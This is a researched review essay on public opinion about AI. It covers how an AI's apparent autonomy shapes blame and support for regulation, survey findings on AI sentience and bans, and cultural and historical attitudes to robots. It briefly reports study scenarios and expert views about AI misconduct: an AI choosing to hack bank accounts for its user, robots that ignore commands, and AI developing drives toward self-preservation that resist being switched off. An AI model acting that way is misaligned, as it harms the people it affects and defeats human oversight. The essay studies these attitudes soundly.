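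In Experiment 4, the 95% confidence interval for the effect of autonomy on support for bans runs from about −0.1 to 0.1 standard deviations, so reading about one autonomous assistant doesn't change support for these bans much. But one of the bans was on developing sentient AI, and the experiments are weaker evidence about rules that would apply to an AI like Corion, such as requiring it to ask permission before it changes its goals.

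### Robots that can ignore orders

An earlier experiment did find an effect on support for restrictions. In *Can we control it?*, Złotowski, Yogeeswaran and Bartneck (2017) showed US participants a video of robots performing various tasks. They presented the robots either as autonomous and able to disregard human commands, or as able only to follow commands. People who saw the supposedly autonomous robots found robots in general more threatening, had more negative attitudes toward them and opposed robotics research more strongly.

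The study distinguished *realistic threats*, which concern jobs, resources and safety, from *identity threats*, which concern what makes humans distinctive. Describing robots as autonomous increased both kinds of perceived threat. Both statistically accounted for part of the increase in opposition to research, and realistic threats were often the stronger factor. This gives some support to the idea that people fear for human uniqueness, but more to the idea that they fear practical harm. The study doesn't prove that either kind of threat caused the opposition, because the researchers randomly assigned participants to descriptions of the robots, not to levels of perceived threat.

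The results may differ mainly because of the kind of disobedience described. The autonomous Corion ignores its calculations to read about the wind, which is not very alarming, but a robot that can disregard commands might be impossible to stop. Lack of control is part of dread, which Slovic linked to support for strict regulation. The outcomes also differed. Opposition to robotics research is more closely related to a video about robots than a ban on AI-enhanced humans is to an office assistant.

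We can't tell which of these differences mattered, because the studies also used different machines, media and participants. A better comparison would vary independence and obedience separately. For example, one assistant might choose its own tasks but always stop when told, while another might wait for instructions but sometimes refuse them. If only refusal increased support for restrictions, people would be reacting to a loss of control rather than to autonomy in general.

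A robot that can disregard commands is plainly an agent, so the experiment supports the view that people fear agents, but not the view that they fear things that are hard to classify.

### Agent wording and blame

Seeing an AI as an agent could also affect whom people want overseen, because they may blame the AI instead of its user or maker. In *Agents without Agency*, Timaite and Castelle argue that companies have an incentive to encourage this. They see agency as a status that people grant to each other and sometimes to machines, not a property that a model has more or less of. They argue that persuading the public to grant a model this status can shift blame from the company to an opaque neural network. Their argument is based on social theory and a reading of AI research papers, not on evidence of how people react.

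In *Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators* (2025), psychology and linguistics students read about "Dr. AI", a language model whose dangerous health advice put many patients in the hospital. Two versions described the same events, but the grammar made Dr. AI the one doing things in one and an instrument in the other. This is similar to the difference between "Scan AI saved many lives by helping doctors find cancer" and "Doctors saved many lives by using Scan AI to find cancer". The students then rated from 1 to 100 how responsible the AI, the company and the patients were. The researchers recruited 157 students and analyzed the answers of the 122 who finished and could recall the key details.

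The students held the company most responsible (70 on average), followed by the AI (49) and the patients (43). The average ratings didn't differ between the two wordings. But the ratings were far from a bell curve, so the researchers used a model based on the order of the ratings that also accounted for students' experience with AI. In this model, the agent wording made students hold the company less responsible. It also made students with less AI experience, but not those with more, hold the AI more responsible.

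The result for the company is tentative. The researchers describe the effect as stronger among students with more AI experience, but the published statistics for the wording and for its interaction with experience have opposite signs, which would normally mean that the effect weakens or reverses as experience increases. The more experienced group was also small and not very experienced. Half of the students rated their experience at 10 out of 100 or lower, and in their chart the researchers counted anyone above about 20 as experienced.

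The students disagreed about how responsible the AI was, much as the children disagreed about Robovie, but the average rating doesn't show this. The most common ratings were 0, 50 and 100. Some students apparently thought software can't be responsible for anything, while others held it fully responsible.

### Blame when the AI chooses the means

Besides changing the wording, researchers can make an AI seem like an agent by changing what it decides. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, did this in five experiments with people in the UK and the US. In their story, an AI makes money for a user by hacking bank accounts. One experiment, with about 160 people, compared three versions of the story. The table shows the average blame on a scale from 0 to 100.

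| Who decided what | Blame on the AI | Blame on the user |
|---|---|---|
| The user chose the goal and the hacking | 47 | 87 |
| The user chose the goal, and the AI chose the hacking | 74 | 50 |
| The AI chose both | 73 | 49 |

Like Claude Code, the AI in the middle version has features of both a tool and an agent. People blamed it about as much as the AI that chose its own goal, so on the curve test, blame rises and then levels off. Blame is not the same as fear, but if a mixed status made people judge an AI especially harshly, we would expect blame to peak in the middle.

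The first version differs from the others in more than the AI's agency, because its user deliberately asks for a crime. Much of the extra blame on that user must come from the request. The other two versions are easier to compare because the user is innocent in both. Giving the AI its own goal as well as its own methods made almost no difference to how much blame the user or the AI received.

Carro and Lagnado also swapped the roles, so that the AI gave the instructions and a human did the hacking. When the hacker was ordered to hack, people rated a human hacker's blame at about 87 and an AI hacker's at 47. When the hacker chose to hack, the ratings were 94 and 74. People blamed the AI less than the human in both cases, but the gap was half as large when the hacker made the decision. This suggests that they treat an AI that chooses its methods as more responsible than a tool but less responsible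 than a person.

### What this could mean for overseeing companies

Another of these experiments added the company that developed the AI to the story. In the version where the user ordered the hacking, the company had found in testing that its system could attack banks, but released it anyway to beat competitors. In the version where the AI chose the hacking, the company had skipped the tests. The AI received more blame when it chose the hacking (68 compared with 49), but the blame on the developer didn't change significantly. Adding the developer reduced the blame on the user but hardly affected the blame on the AI.

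This is evidence against the worry that people blame a developer less when its AI acts as an agent, but the two versions differed in more than the AI's agency. Knowingly releasing a dangerous system, as the company did in the first version, may seem worse than skipping tests, as it did in the second. That should lower the blame on the developer in the second version. But the first version also had a criminal user, who may have drawn blame away from the company. These differences could have canceled each other out or hidden an effect of the AI's agency.

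The user may benefit more than the company when people see an AI as an agent. In the last experiment, Carro and Lagnado split the AI into a language model that planned the hacking and an "agentic tool" that carried it out. When the AI chose the hacking, this split lowered the blame on the user from 50 to 28. If people react to real products the same way, a business that uses an AI agent carelessly might escape some blame because the product has several parts.

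None of these studies asked about regulation, and blaming a company for past harm is different from wanting oversight of what it does next. A reader who blames Dr. AI might want it taken off the market but see no need to inspect the company's other products. The company might also find it easier to argue in court that the AI was at fault. *Agentive linguistic framing* notes that some companies have already tried to deny legal responsibility for information their AIs produce.

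People can blame an agent and still hold someone else responsible for it. For example, they see a dog as an agent, but they expect its owner to keep it on a leash and pay for the damage if it bites. If they think of AI the same way, seeing it as an agent could increase their support for rules on the companies that release it.

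## Surveys linking beliefs about AI minds to risk and regulation

The Corion experiments briefly changed how people pictured one imaginary assistant. Surveys measure what people already believe about AI and what they want governments to do about it. Survey samples are often larger and more representative of the general public, but researchers can't assign beliefs at random, so it is harder to tell which beliefs cause which.

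### Support for rules, slowdowns and bans

On average, adults in seven countries agree that AI requires regulation, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) report in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*. In December 2025, 14,239 people rated their agreement from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree), and the average was 5.28. Country averages ranged from 4.77 in India to 5.59 in China, with the US at 5.40.

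People can agree that AI "requires regulation" without committing to much, so the researchers also had them choose between proposals. Each proposal aimed either to protect people's safety or to strengthen innovation, had either governments or technology firms write the rules, and was either national or international. The researchers combined these features at random, and each person judged nine pairs of proposals. People chose a proposal about 12.5 percentage points more often when it aimed at safety, about 3 points more often when governments would write the rules, and about 3 points more often when it was international.

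Even the less popular features got average ratings above the midpoint of the scale. Some of the support for "regulation" therefore extends to rules that companies would write themselves to help the industry grow, which is very different from wanting to restrict AI.

The Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey, which the Sentience Institute runs in the US, is a better source on support for slowdowns and bans. In *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*, Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues (2025) analyzed the answers that 1,099 adults gave between May and July 2023, also on seven-point scales. Support averaged 4.90 for government regulation that slows AI development, 4.66 for a ban on developing AI smarter than humans, and 4.82 for a global ban on developing sentient AI. Respondents were about as willing to ban advanced AI as to slow it down. Support for slowing AI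 and support for banning it were fairly closely correlated (*r* = 0.64), but many people still favored one more than the other.

Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025) found much less support for a ban. For *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, they surveyed 825 US adults in May 2024 about AI that can perceive and feel. Only 31% agreed that governments should ban it, and 41% disagreed. Six months later, 66% of participants in the AIMS survey supported a nearly identical ban, on developing sentient AI, according to *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2026).

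Part of the gap comes from how the researchers counted. The AIMS percentages leave out people with no opinion. If we count only the people who agreed or disagreed in the other survey, support for a ban rises to 31 / (31 + 41), or 43%, which still leaves a gap of 23 points. The wording also differed, and Bullock and colleagues acknowledge that AIMS questions focused on risk and safety may have steered participants. Dreksler and colleagues gave people milder options to endorse, such as regulation. A single percentage from either survey is therefore a poor guide to how many Americans would back an actual ban. Comparisons between questions or groups within one survey are safer.

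### Changes in how people see AI minds

Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues (2024), in *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds*, describe AIMS as the first nationally representative survey on sentient AI. They ran it once in 2021 and twice in 2023, with 3,500 participants in total, and registered their plans in advance. They asked how much mind existing AIs have, whether any are already sentient, how soon sentient ones might arrive, and how much harm AI could do.

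In 2021, people saw more mind in AI than the researchers had predicted. By 2023, they saw even more mind in AI, expected more harm from it, and felt more moral concern for it. Their median guess was that sentient AI would arrive in five years. Support for banning the development of sentient AI rose from 58% in 2021 to 62% in 2023 and 66% in 2024. With roughly 1,000 people in each wave, either four-point increase could be due to chance, but the full eight-point rise is unlikely to be.

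These trends are consistent with the idea that people fear AI more as they see more mind in it, but other explanations fit equally well. Between the 2021 and 2023 surveys, ChatGPT came out, AI became far more capable, and its risks became a regular subject in the news. Because all these changes happened across the country over the same period, their timing can't show which one drove the others.

The 2024 wave is more useful because it let people say they were unsure. When asked whether sentient AIs already exist, 17% said yes, 45% said no and 38% were not sure. A similar share (40%) were not sure whether sentient AIs are possible. These answers are better evidence that individuals are in doubt than an average near the middle of a scale would be. But the questions are about whether AI can feel, and someone who is unsure about that may still be certain that their own chatbot is a tool. People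 may also answer "not sure" because they have never thought about the question. Nearly half of the participants (48%) reported none of the listed experiences with AI, which included having a conversation with one.

For comparison, the researchers gave the same survey to 1,510 people from Prolific, a website where many academics recruit participants. In the Prolific group, 64% had talked with an AI, compared with 29% of the main sample. The Prolific group also saw less mind in AI (41 compared with 46, on a scale from 0 to 100), felt less threatened by it (4.47 compared with 4.72 out of 7) and were less likely to support the ban (57% compared with 66%).

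The Prolific group saw less mind in AI and felt less threatened by it, but the researchers' breakdown of the differences suggests a more complicated relationship between the two. People with more frequent exposure to AI tended to see more mind in it but feel less threatened. People who had had more kinds of experience with AI, such as a conversation or a book about AI ethics, tended to feel more threatened. Most of the gap in perceived mind remained unexplained after the researchers accounted for demographics and exposure.

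### The public and AI researchers

Dreksler and colleagues also surveyed 582 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. They asked both groups about AI with *subjective experience*, meaning the ability to experience the world from a point of view, including seeing, hearing, and feeling pleasure or pain.

The median member of the public put the chance of such AI existing at 5% in 2024, 30% by 2034 and 60% by 2100. The median researcher said 1%, 25% and 70%. The public gave a median chance of 25% that it would never exist, compared with 10% for researchers.

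A majority of the public (59%) agreed that AI with subjective experience would be more dangerous to humanity than AI without it, and 14% disagreed. Among researchers, 46% agreed and 25% disagreed. The groups differed more on regulation. While 66% of the public wanted governments to regulate such AI immediately, researchers were almost evenly split, with 41% in favor and 40% against. Most researchers (66%) opposed a government ban.

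Since the two groups made similar forecasts, different beliefs about whether AI will have a mind can't be the main reason they disagree about policy. Researchers may trust developers more, see greater benefits in AI, or dislike rules that would restrict their own work.

The public also distinguished between disapproving of a technology and wanting the state to prohibit it. Forty-one percent said developers should never choose to build AI with subjective experience, and 31% disagreed. The figures were reversed for a government ban, with 31% in favor and 41% opposed. A survey that asked only one of these questions would misrepresent public opinion.

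More people wanted immediate regulation than thought such AI was especially dangerous. Each participant saw a random seven of fourteen statements, so the two figures come from partly different people. Still, they suggest that danger isn't the only reason for wanting rules. Regulating a machine that can suffer might protect the machine. Dreksler and colleagues point out a similar ambiguity in another of their questions, where 85% of the public and 68% of researchers wanted developers to start putting safeguards in place now. The question didn't specify the risks or who faced them.

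The 59% figure is also weak evidence about how people see things that are hard to classify, because the question stipulates that the AI has subjective experience and so removes any doubt about whether it does. People who called it more dangerous may fear a machine that feels, or they may have assumed, as participants in one of the Corion experiments did, that such a machine would also act on its own.

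### Perceived risk and trust as predictors

Bullock and colleagues examined who supports AI slowdowns and bans. They measured perceived risk with four statements: that AI is likely to cause human extinction, that it may harm the respondent, that it may harm people in the US, and that it may harm future generations. They also measured trust in governments, in AI companies, and in AI systems such as chatbots and robots.

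They then used regression, which estimates how support differs between people who differ on one factor but are alike on the others in the model. The table shows standardized coefficients, so a coefficient of 0.49 means that a person one standard deviation higher on that factor is expected to be 0.49 standard deviations higher on support. The models also control for age, gender, income, education, ethnicity, politics and exposure to AI.

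| | Slowdown, without perceived risk | Slowdown, with perceived risk | Bans, without perceived risk | Bans, with perceived risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in government | 0.23 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| Trust in AI companies | −0.27 | −0.14 | −0.11 | 0.05 (not significant) |
| Trust in AI systems | −0.37 | −0.18 | −0.39 | −0.16 |
| Perceived risk | not included | 0.49 | not included | 0.59 |
| Variation explained | 28% | 46% | 20% | 46% |

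Perceived risk was by far the strongest predictor of support for slowdowns and bans. Someone one standard deviation above average in perceived risk would score about 0.8 points higher on the seven-point scale for slowdowns and about 1.0 point higher on the scale for bans. Demographics and exposure to AI alone explained only 8% of the variation in support for slowdowns and 6% for bans.

Trust in government had almost no simple correlation with support for slowdowns (−0.05) or bans (−0.01). Bullock and colleagues conclude that people with more trust in government favor regulation, but the coefficients for this trust are positive only when comparing people with the same levels of trust in companies and AI systems. People who trusted governments also tended to trust companies and AI systems, and those forms of trust went with less support.

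Two of the three questions behind the measure also asked whether governments have the power to regulate AI, which isn't the same as trusting them. On the one question that asked directly about trust in governments, people with more trust supported slowdowns less (*r* = −0.28, before adjustment). Lundgren and Tallberg found no clear association between trust in government and support for regulation.

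Perceived risk also predicted support in their seven-country data, though less strongly. After adjustment for other factors, people who saw AI as more of a risk than an opportunity scored 0.63 points higher on support for regulation than people who saw it as more of an opportunity. The difference between people with high and low education was about the same (0.66 points). Together, the factors explained 15% of the variation in support.

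In these results, people who placed AI exactly halfway between opportunity and risk supported regulation the least, scoring 0.21 points below those who saw it as an opportunity. If mixed feelings about AI made people want it controlled, this group should have scored higher. But some of them may have picked the middle answer to every question. In the whole sample, 39% failed a demanding attention check that told them which two answers to select.

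Lundgren and Tallberg asked people how predictable AI's consequences are for society. Those who found them unpredictable more strongly preferred rules that put safety ahead of innovation. But uncertainty about consequences differs from doubt about AI's category, since an economist can be certain that AI is a tool and still not know how it will affect employment.

### A network of German opinions

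Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli (2025), in *Understanding support for AI regulation*, tried to map how opinions depend on one another, whereas regression treats each factor as a separate influence on the outcome. They used a telephone survey of 1,506 people in Germany from June 2023, when the European Union's AI Act was still a proposal.

Their method, a Bayesian network, draws arrows between variables and estimates how likely each answer is, given the answers that point to it. If *X*₁ to *X*ₙ are the survey answers, the network assumes that

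*P*(*X*₁, …, *X*ₙ) = *P*(*X*₁ | its parents) × … × *P*(*X*ₙ | its parents),

where a variable's *parents* are the ones with arrows leading directly to it. A computer searched for the arrows that best fit the data, within limits that the researchers set. For example, opinions couldn't influence age. The arrows describe patterns of association, and most of them could run the other way in reality.

In the model, three variables directly influenced support for legal requirements: people's opinions of the planned EU rules, how they intended to vote, and whether they had recently come across AI in the media. Fear that AI will become uncontrollable influenced support indirectly, through people's opinions of the EU rules.

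| Opinion of the EU rules | Share of people | Support for legal requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Not strict enough | 32% | 93% |
| Appropriate | 49% | 92% |
| Too strict | 11% | 73% |
| Don't know | 8% | 88% |

Cremaschi and colleagues report that opinions of the EU rules account for 33% of the variance in support. This seems far too high for a question that 90% of people answer the same way. The share of the differences between people's actual answers can be estimated from the table as

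Σ *w*(*s* − 0.90)² / (0.90 × 0.10),

where *w* is each group's share of people and *s* is its level of support. The result is only about 4.5%. The published percentages for voting intention and media exposure are too high by the same factor of about seven, so they probably describe variation in the model's predictions instead of in people's answers. The ranking of the three influences still holds.

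The same probabilities show that fear of losing control is linked to how strict people want AI rules to be, but barely to whether they want rules at all. Among people who strongly agreed that AI will become uncontrollable, 48% thought the EU rules were not strict enough, compared with 17% of those who strongly disagreed. Following the network from fear through opinions of the EU rules gives expected support for legal requirements of about 91% in the first group and 88% in the second. Researchers who ask only whether AI should be regulated could easily miss the effect of fear.

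### Whether ordinary concerns are enough

Concerns about jobs and privacy, along with trust and perceived benefits, could explain much of the demand for regulation without anomaly theory, though the evidence for each is uneven.

Bullock and colleagues cite an experiment by Heinrich and Witko in which emphasizing that AI could replace workers increased support for regulation among people who knew more about technology. As an experiment, this is stronger evidence than a correlation. Lundgren and Tallberg found no difference in support between occupations, but this is weak evidence against the idea that fear of job loss increases support, since a manager and a factory worker may both fear losing their jobs. People who expected AI to affect them badly at work did prefer rules that put safety first.

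Privacy is harder to assess. The German interviewers asked people who saw AI as a risk why they did, and the answers included jobs, loss of control, misuse, data and misinformation, and uncertainty about society. Within this group, the strongest predictors of support for legal requirements were again opinions of the EU rules and voting intention. Concern about privacy may be strong but still not predict support for regulation, if supporters and opponents share it.

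In the regression table, greater trust in companies is associated with less support for slowdowns. Trust was no longer associated with support for bans once the researchers controlled for perceived risk, perhaps because people who trust the companies expect less harm. Perceived benefits seem to affect support for regulation partly by reducing fear. In Germany, 64% of people who strongly rejected the idea that AI will make life easier strongly agreed that it will become uncontrollable, compared with 23% of those who strongly accepted that idea.

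These results can be explained without anomaly theory, but they are consistent with it. In the theory, AI's unclear status raises perceived risk, which then raises support for oversight. Bullock and colleagues tested something like the second step and found a strong association. Their model includes no measure of how much mind people see in AI or how sure they are about what it is.

Even the association between perceived risk and support for bans may not be causal. Distrust of technology companies could cause both, as it could in the Corion experiments, or support for bans could increase perceived risk, as Douglas's account of danger suggests. If the regression estimate is causal, raising perceived risk by half a standard deviation would raise support by about 0.3. The Corion descriptions never raised perceived harm that much, so those experiments can't confirm or refute the estimate.

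Researchers could use the publicly available AIMS data to partly test anomaly theory by comparing perceived threat among the 17% who think sentient AI exists, the 45% who think it doesn't and the 38% who aren't sure. The unsure group should fall between the other two if people fear AI more the more mind they see in it, but should feel the most threatened if doubt itself is frightening. The comparison should leave out people who have barely encountered AI, because their "not sure" may mean very little.

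Researchers who then study support for bans should first estimate the total effect of doubt and only afterward add perceived risk to the model. Adjusting for perceived risk from the start, like adjusting for perceived capability, could remove the effect they are looking for.

### Knowledge, the tool view and complacency

If thinking of AI as a tool makes people complacent, people who see it that way should be less concerned about AI than their knowledge warrants. The most relevant survey of experts is in Field (2025), *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at a leading machine-learning conference, and 111 responded. About 66% of respondents were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were AI safety researchers.

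The experts disagreed about whether future AI will be a tool. Some 37% agreed that "future AIs will be tools without their own goals or drives", while 51% expected advanced systems to develop drives toward self-preservation and control. Those who held the tool view also tended to think that catastrophic risks are overstated and that we can always turn off an AI that misbehaves. Field calls this the "controllable tool" perspective and contrasts it with an "uncontrollable agent" perspective. These correlations don't show that experts fall into two separate camps, since many could hold a mild version of either view.

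Field also asked how well the experts knew certain concepts from AI safety research, including *instrumental convergence*, the idea that AIs with very different goals would tend to pursue the same subgoals, such as staying switched on. Only 21% knew it well or fairly well. Of those, 29% held the tool view, compared with 41% of the rest. The familiar group contained about two dozen people, so a difference of this size could easily be due to chance.

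The result is more convincing for *scalable oversight*, meaning methods for supervising AI that is more capable than its supervisors. Among experts who knew the idea, 15% thought we can always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of those who didn't know it.

Field suggests that some experts are skeptical about AI risk because they don't know the research. The reverse is just as plausible, since experts who already see AI as a potential agent have more reason to read about controlling it. Recruitment could also produce the pattern. Experts interested in the subject may have been more likely to answer the email, and most of the safety researchers came from a fellowship on AI safety, where they would have learned both the vocabulary and the arguments. On a five-point scale, the safety researchers averaged 1.6 for agreement that catastrophic risks are overstated, while academics averaged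 3.3. Even ten people that different from the rest could account for much of the weak overall correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and agreeing with that statement (*r* = −0.23).

Field gave each expert one of four randomly assigned texts to read, including an excerpt by the AI researcher Stuart Russell about the difficulty of aligning AI with human values and a magazine article that didn't mention catastrophic risk. The experts' views hardly changed. This is some evidence against the idea that unfamiliarity alone keeps experts skeptical, but a short excerpt can't replace years of reading, and only 87 people finished that part of the survey.

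This evidence also doesn't justify calling the skeptics complacent, because an expert who has never heard of instrumental convergence can't be ignoring it. Skeptics may also know things that the worried experts don't. In Field's sample, the most concerned experts were slightly less familiar with standard machine-learning concepts.

Among the general public, knowing more about AI doesn't seem to reduce interest in controlling it. Lundgren and Tallberg asked three factual questions, such as which of several companies works on AI. After adjusting for education and other factors, they found that people who answered all three correctly scored 0.26 points higher on support for regulation than people who didn't. Using AI may have a different effect. Bullock and colleagues found that Americans with more exposure to AI were less supportive of slowing it down, but the difference disappeared once the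 researchers accounted for trust. Frequent users may have come to trust AI because it worked well for them, or people who already trusted it may use it more. To tell whether either group is complacent, researchers would need to know how often the AI had made mistakes and whether users had noticed.

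## Comparisons across cultures, periods and laws

If AI bothers people because it blurs the line between persons and things, it should bother them less where that line is less strict. In *Does Japan really have robot mania?*, MacDorman, Vasudevan and Ho (2008) cite Douglas on the food laws of Leviticus and argue that unease about things that straddle two categories may not be universal. For example, some cultures push intersex people to be either male or female, while others have room for a third gender. Shinto, Japan's original religion, grew out of animism, the belief that spirits can inhabit objects. If a stone can have a spirit, perhaps a robot can too. Judaism, Christianity and Islam, by contrast, forbid idols, and building a machine in the human image could look like usurping God's role.

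The theory predicts that making a robot more humanlike lowers people's comfort less in Japan than in the United States. It doesn't predict that Japanese people will like all robots more than Americans do, because a welding arm is plainly a machine in both countries.

### Humanlike robots in Japan and the United States

Castelo and Sarvary (2022), in *Cross-Cultural Differences in Comfort with Humanlike Robots*, compared comfort with robots across cultures in three online experiments. They asked people how creeped out, uneasy and unnerved they would feel around a robot, then reversed the answers to get a comfort score from 0 to 10.

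In the first experiment, 250 Americans and 143 Japanese people each saw one of three home robots. Americans gave Jibo, which looks almost nothing like a person, an average score of 7.24, and the very humanlike Nadine 4.87. Japanese participants gave Jibo 6.15 and Nadine 5.47, a difference small enough to be due to chance. But the survey was in English, so the Japanese participants may not have been typical.

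The second experiment, with 200 Americans and 193 Japanese people, used a Japanese translation. It also included a photograph of the roboticist who built Nadine in her own likeness. Some participants read that the photograph showed a human, and others that it showed a robot.

| What participants saw | Comfort in the US | Comfort in Japan |
|---|---|---|
| The woman, labeled as a human | 8.35 | 7.42 |
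| Kuri, a robot that looks only slightly human | 6.77 | 6.97 |
| The same woman, labeled as a robot | 4.61 | 5.68 |
| Nadine | 3.34 | 5.19 |

Changing the label from "human" to "robot" lowered comfort by 3.7 points in the US and 1.7 points in Japan. The picture stayed the same, so the drop must come from what people believed they were looking at, not from mismatched features. People may have been uncomfortable with a blurred category, but they might also have worried that such a robot could deceive or replace them.

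Castelo and Sarvary say in their summary that making robots more humanlike doesn't reduce comfort among Japanese participants. That fits their first experiment but not this one, in which Japanese comfort fell by 1.8 points between Kuri and Nadine. The Japanese averages span 2.2 points, compared with 5.0 for the American ones, but this difference could also come from how people use rating scales. If Japanese participants tend to stay closer to the middle of a scale, almost any effect will look smaller in their ratings.

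That explanation can't account for the third experiment, because using less of a scale can shrink a difference but can't reverse it. About 200 people in each country read about Pepper, a customer service robot described as able or unable to understand and express emotions. Giving Pepper this ability lowered American comfort from 6.78 to 5.86 but raised Japanese comfort from 5.02 to 5.64. The Japanese increase is borderline (*p* = .058, or .044 after adjusting for age and gender), but the difference between the countries is clear (*p* = .001).

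This is the best support for the theory from these comparisons. Still, Japanese participants were no more comfortable than Americans with the emotional Pepper. The two groups differed mainly in how they felt about the Pepper without emotions, which should be less anomalous.

### Findings that contradict the familiar picture

In *How Do People Accept Robot in Public Space?*, Zeng, Fechner and colleagues (2026) showed 176 Germans and 169 Japanese people a picture of a self-driving cleaning robot about a meter tall. The Japanese participants reported more fear (*d* = 0.40, calculated from the published averages) and felt more physically threatened (*d* = 0.48), despite Japan's reputation for loving robots. They were also slightly less willing to accept such robots in their city, averaging 5.44 out of 7 compared with 5.74 among Germans.

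A cleaning robot doesn't look human, so the greater fear reported by Japanese respondents contradicts the stereotype about Japan more than it contradicts anomaly theory. This comparison also has the same problem with rating scales. Japanese answers were less spread out than German ones on 19 of the 21 measures, and the Japanese averages for fear, threat, trust, joy and acceptance were closer to the middle of the scale. A habit of answering near the middle could therefore make Japanese people look less bothered by androids in one study and more afraid of cleaning robots in another.

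MacDorman and colleagues tried to avoid such problems with an implicit association test, which measures how quickly people sort words and pictures. Someone who associates robots with weapons should sort faster when robots and weapons share a key than when humans and weapons do. The participants were university faculty, 479 in the US and 237 in Japan. Because 95% of the Japanese group were men, the fairest comparison is between men. Men in both countries associated pleasant words more with humans than with robots, with the same score of −0.40. They also associated weapons more with robots than with humans, the Americans slightly more strongly (0.23 compared with 0.15).

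When asked directly, the Japanese faculty did report somewhat warmer feelings toward robots. *A Cross-Cultural Comparison on Implicit and Explicit Attitudes Towards Artificial Agents* reports that, among 669 Japanese and Dutch participants, the Japanese also stated more positive attitudes, but the two groups' implicit attitudes did not differ. MacDorman and colleagues suggest that people unsure of their attitudes rely on popular explanations, and that Japanese people see their culture as friendly to robots. But implicit tests may not reveal what people believe, since they may also measure associations absorbed from films and news.

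Results for chatbots don't divide neatly into East and West either. Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues (2025), in *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes*, had 1,100 people in ten countries chat with OpenAI's GPT-4o about everyday topics. On a scale from 1 (completely machinelike) to 5 (completely humanlike), its average rating was 3.98 in Indonesia, Mexico, India, Nigeria, Egypt and Brazil, and 3.29 in the US, Germany, Japan and South Korea.

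Another 2,400 people in six countries used versions of the chatbot designed to seem more or less human. The most humanlike version didn't change how much money people entrusted to the chatbot in a game. In Japan, giving it a human name, informal language and varying response times, without extra warmth, lowered the trust people reported, which is the opposite of what we would expect if humanlike machines bothered Japanese people less. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues warn against firm conclusions about single countries, since each version had only about 100 users per country.

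China and Japan also differ from each other. Chinese adults expected to enjoy a warm conversation with a chatbot more than one with a stranger, while Americans expected the reverse. Japanese adults rated chatbots more favorably, relative to human partners, than Americans did. But Japanese adults were more unnerved than Americans when they read about someone who had bonded with a conversation partner, whether the partner was a chatbot or a human.

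### Animism and other explanations

Castelo and Sarvary found some support for the animist explanation. On a scale from 0 to 10, Japanese participants rated robots 2.93 on average for having a soul, compared with 0.71 among Americans. Even in Japan, then, most people seem to doubt that robots have souls. But Japanese participants who saw more mind, soul and consciousness in robots were also more comfortable with the emotional Pepper (*r* = 0.25), so some people may be more comfortable with a robot because they see it as having a mind.

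It is also unclear how many people hold animist beliefs. According to Yam, Tan and colleagues (2023), in *Cultural Differences in People's Reactions and Applications of Robots*, over 80% of Japanese people take part in some Shinto practices. But people can do so without believing that machines have spirits. MacDorman and colleagues recall that in past interviews, many Japanese researchers cited animism as a reason for Japan's acceptance of robots, but none admitted to believing in it personally.

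Religion also doesn't predict the results for chatbots. People in mostly Muslim Egypt and Indonesia and in mostly Christian Brazil and Mexico saw the chatbot as more humanlike than people in Japan did. People can see a chatbot as humanlike without being comfortable with it, but the animist explanation is based on the assumption that religious traditions shape both.

Yam and colleagues review another explanation, exposure: people may get used to robots by meeting them or by seeing friendly ones in the media, such as the Japanese comic-book hero Astro Boy. But the Japanese men on the faculty had far more experience with robots than the American men (11.8 compared with 7.0 on an index), yet their implicit preference for humans was just as strong. Exposure can also disappoint people. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues suggest that Japanese users may be quicker to notice when a humanlike machine seems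 inauthentic because they are used to such machines.

Economic expectations could matter too. MacDorman and colleagues report that Japanese companies tended to retrain workers whose jobs went to robots, while US companies more often dismissed them. The Japanese government has also promoted robots to help cope with an aging and shrinking population. A Japanese worker who expected to stay employed and trusted the government's plans would have less reason to fear robots, however they were categorized. The experiments on humanlike robots didn't measure job security or trust in institutions, so they can't rule out this explanation.

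Yam and colleagues acknowledge that most of the proposed explanations remain untested. Researchers could test the animist explanation by comparing people in the same country who have similar jobs and similar experience with robots but differ in animist belief. If animist beliefs work by making robots less anomalous, believers should find robots easier to classify as well as less eerie.

Comfort with AI doesn't determine how much oversight people want. In Lundgren and Tallberg's survey of seven countries, support for regulation was highest in China.

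### When computers were monsters

Comparing periods within one country removes some of the differences between cultures. The word "computer" once meant a person who did calculations for a living. In the 1940s and 1950s it came to mean a machine, and Americans heard about these machines long before most could use one.

The army presented its ENIAC computer to the public in 1946. The Washington News called it an "electronic super-brain", the Boston Herald a "Mechanical Einstein", and the Los Alamos Times "a mathematical Frankenstein". *Mechanix Illustrated* printed a picture of the machine over a drawing of a human brain. These descriptions fit Carroll's idea of a monster that combines the living and the lifeless. But reporters also called ENIAC a "magic brain" and praised its speed, so the same combination could also express wonder.

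In December 1951 Edward Murrow introduced the navy's WHIRLWIND computer on the television program *See It Now* and admitted to "considerable trepidation" about interviewing it. The machine flashed "Hello Mr Murrow" on its screen. Murrow then asked whether, like any delicate piece of machinery, it had "a human element". The question put the machine back in the category of tools, with a human operator in charge.

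CBS used UNIVAC to forecast the 1952 presidential election. Its head of news later recalled that the network chose to "humanise" the computer to avoid putting off viewers. When the computer didn't answer, the presenter joked that it was impolite, though the studio had only a teletype machine and UNIVAC was in Philadelphia. CBS therefore expected human qualities to make a computer less frightening, the opposite of what a simple version of anomaly theory predicts.

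With about 5% of the vote counted, UNIVAC predicted a landslide for Dwight Eisenhower. Forecasters had expected a close race, so UNIVAC's engineers assumed the machine was wrong and held back the prediction for two hours. They trusted it too little, as the prediction turned out to be within four electoral votes of the result.

Few people today would call an office computer a Frankenstein. This fits anomaly theory's prediction that unease fades once people have a category for a new machine, even if the machine becomes more capable.

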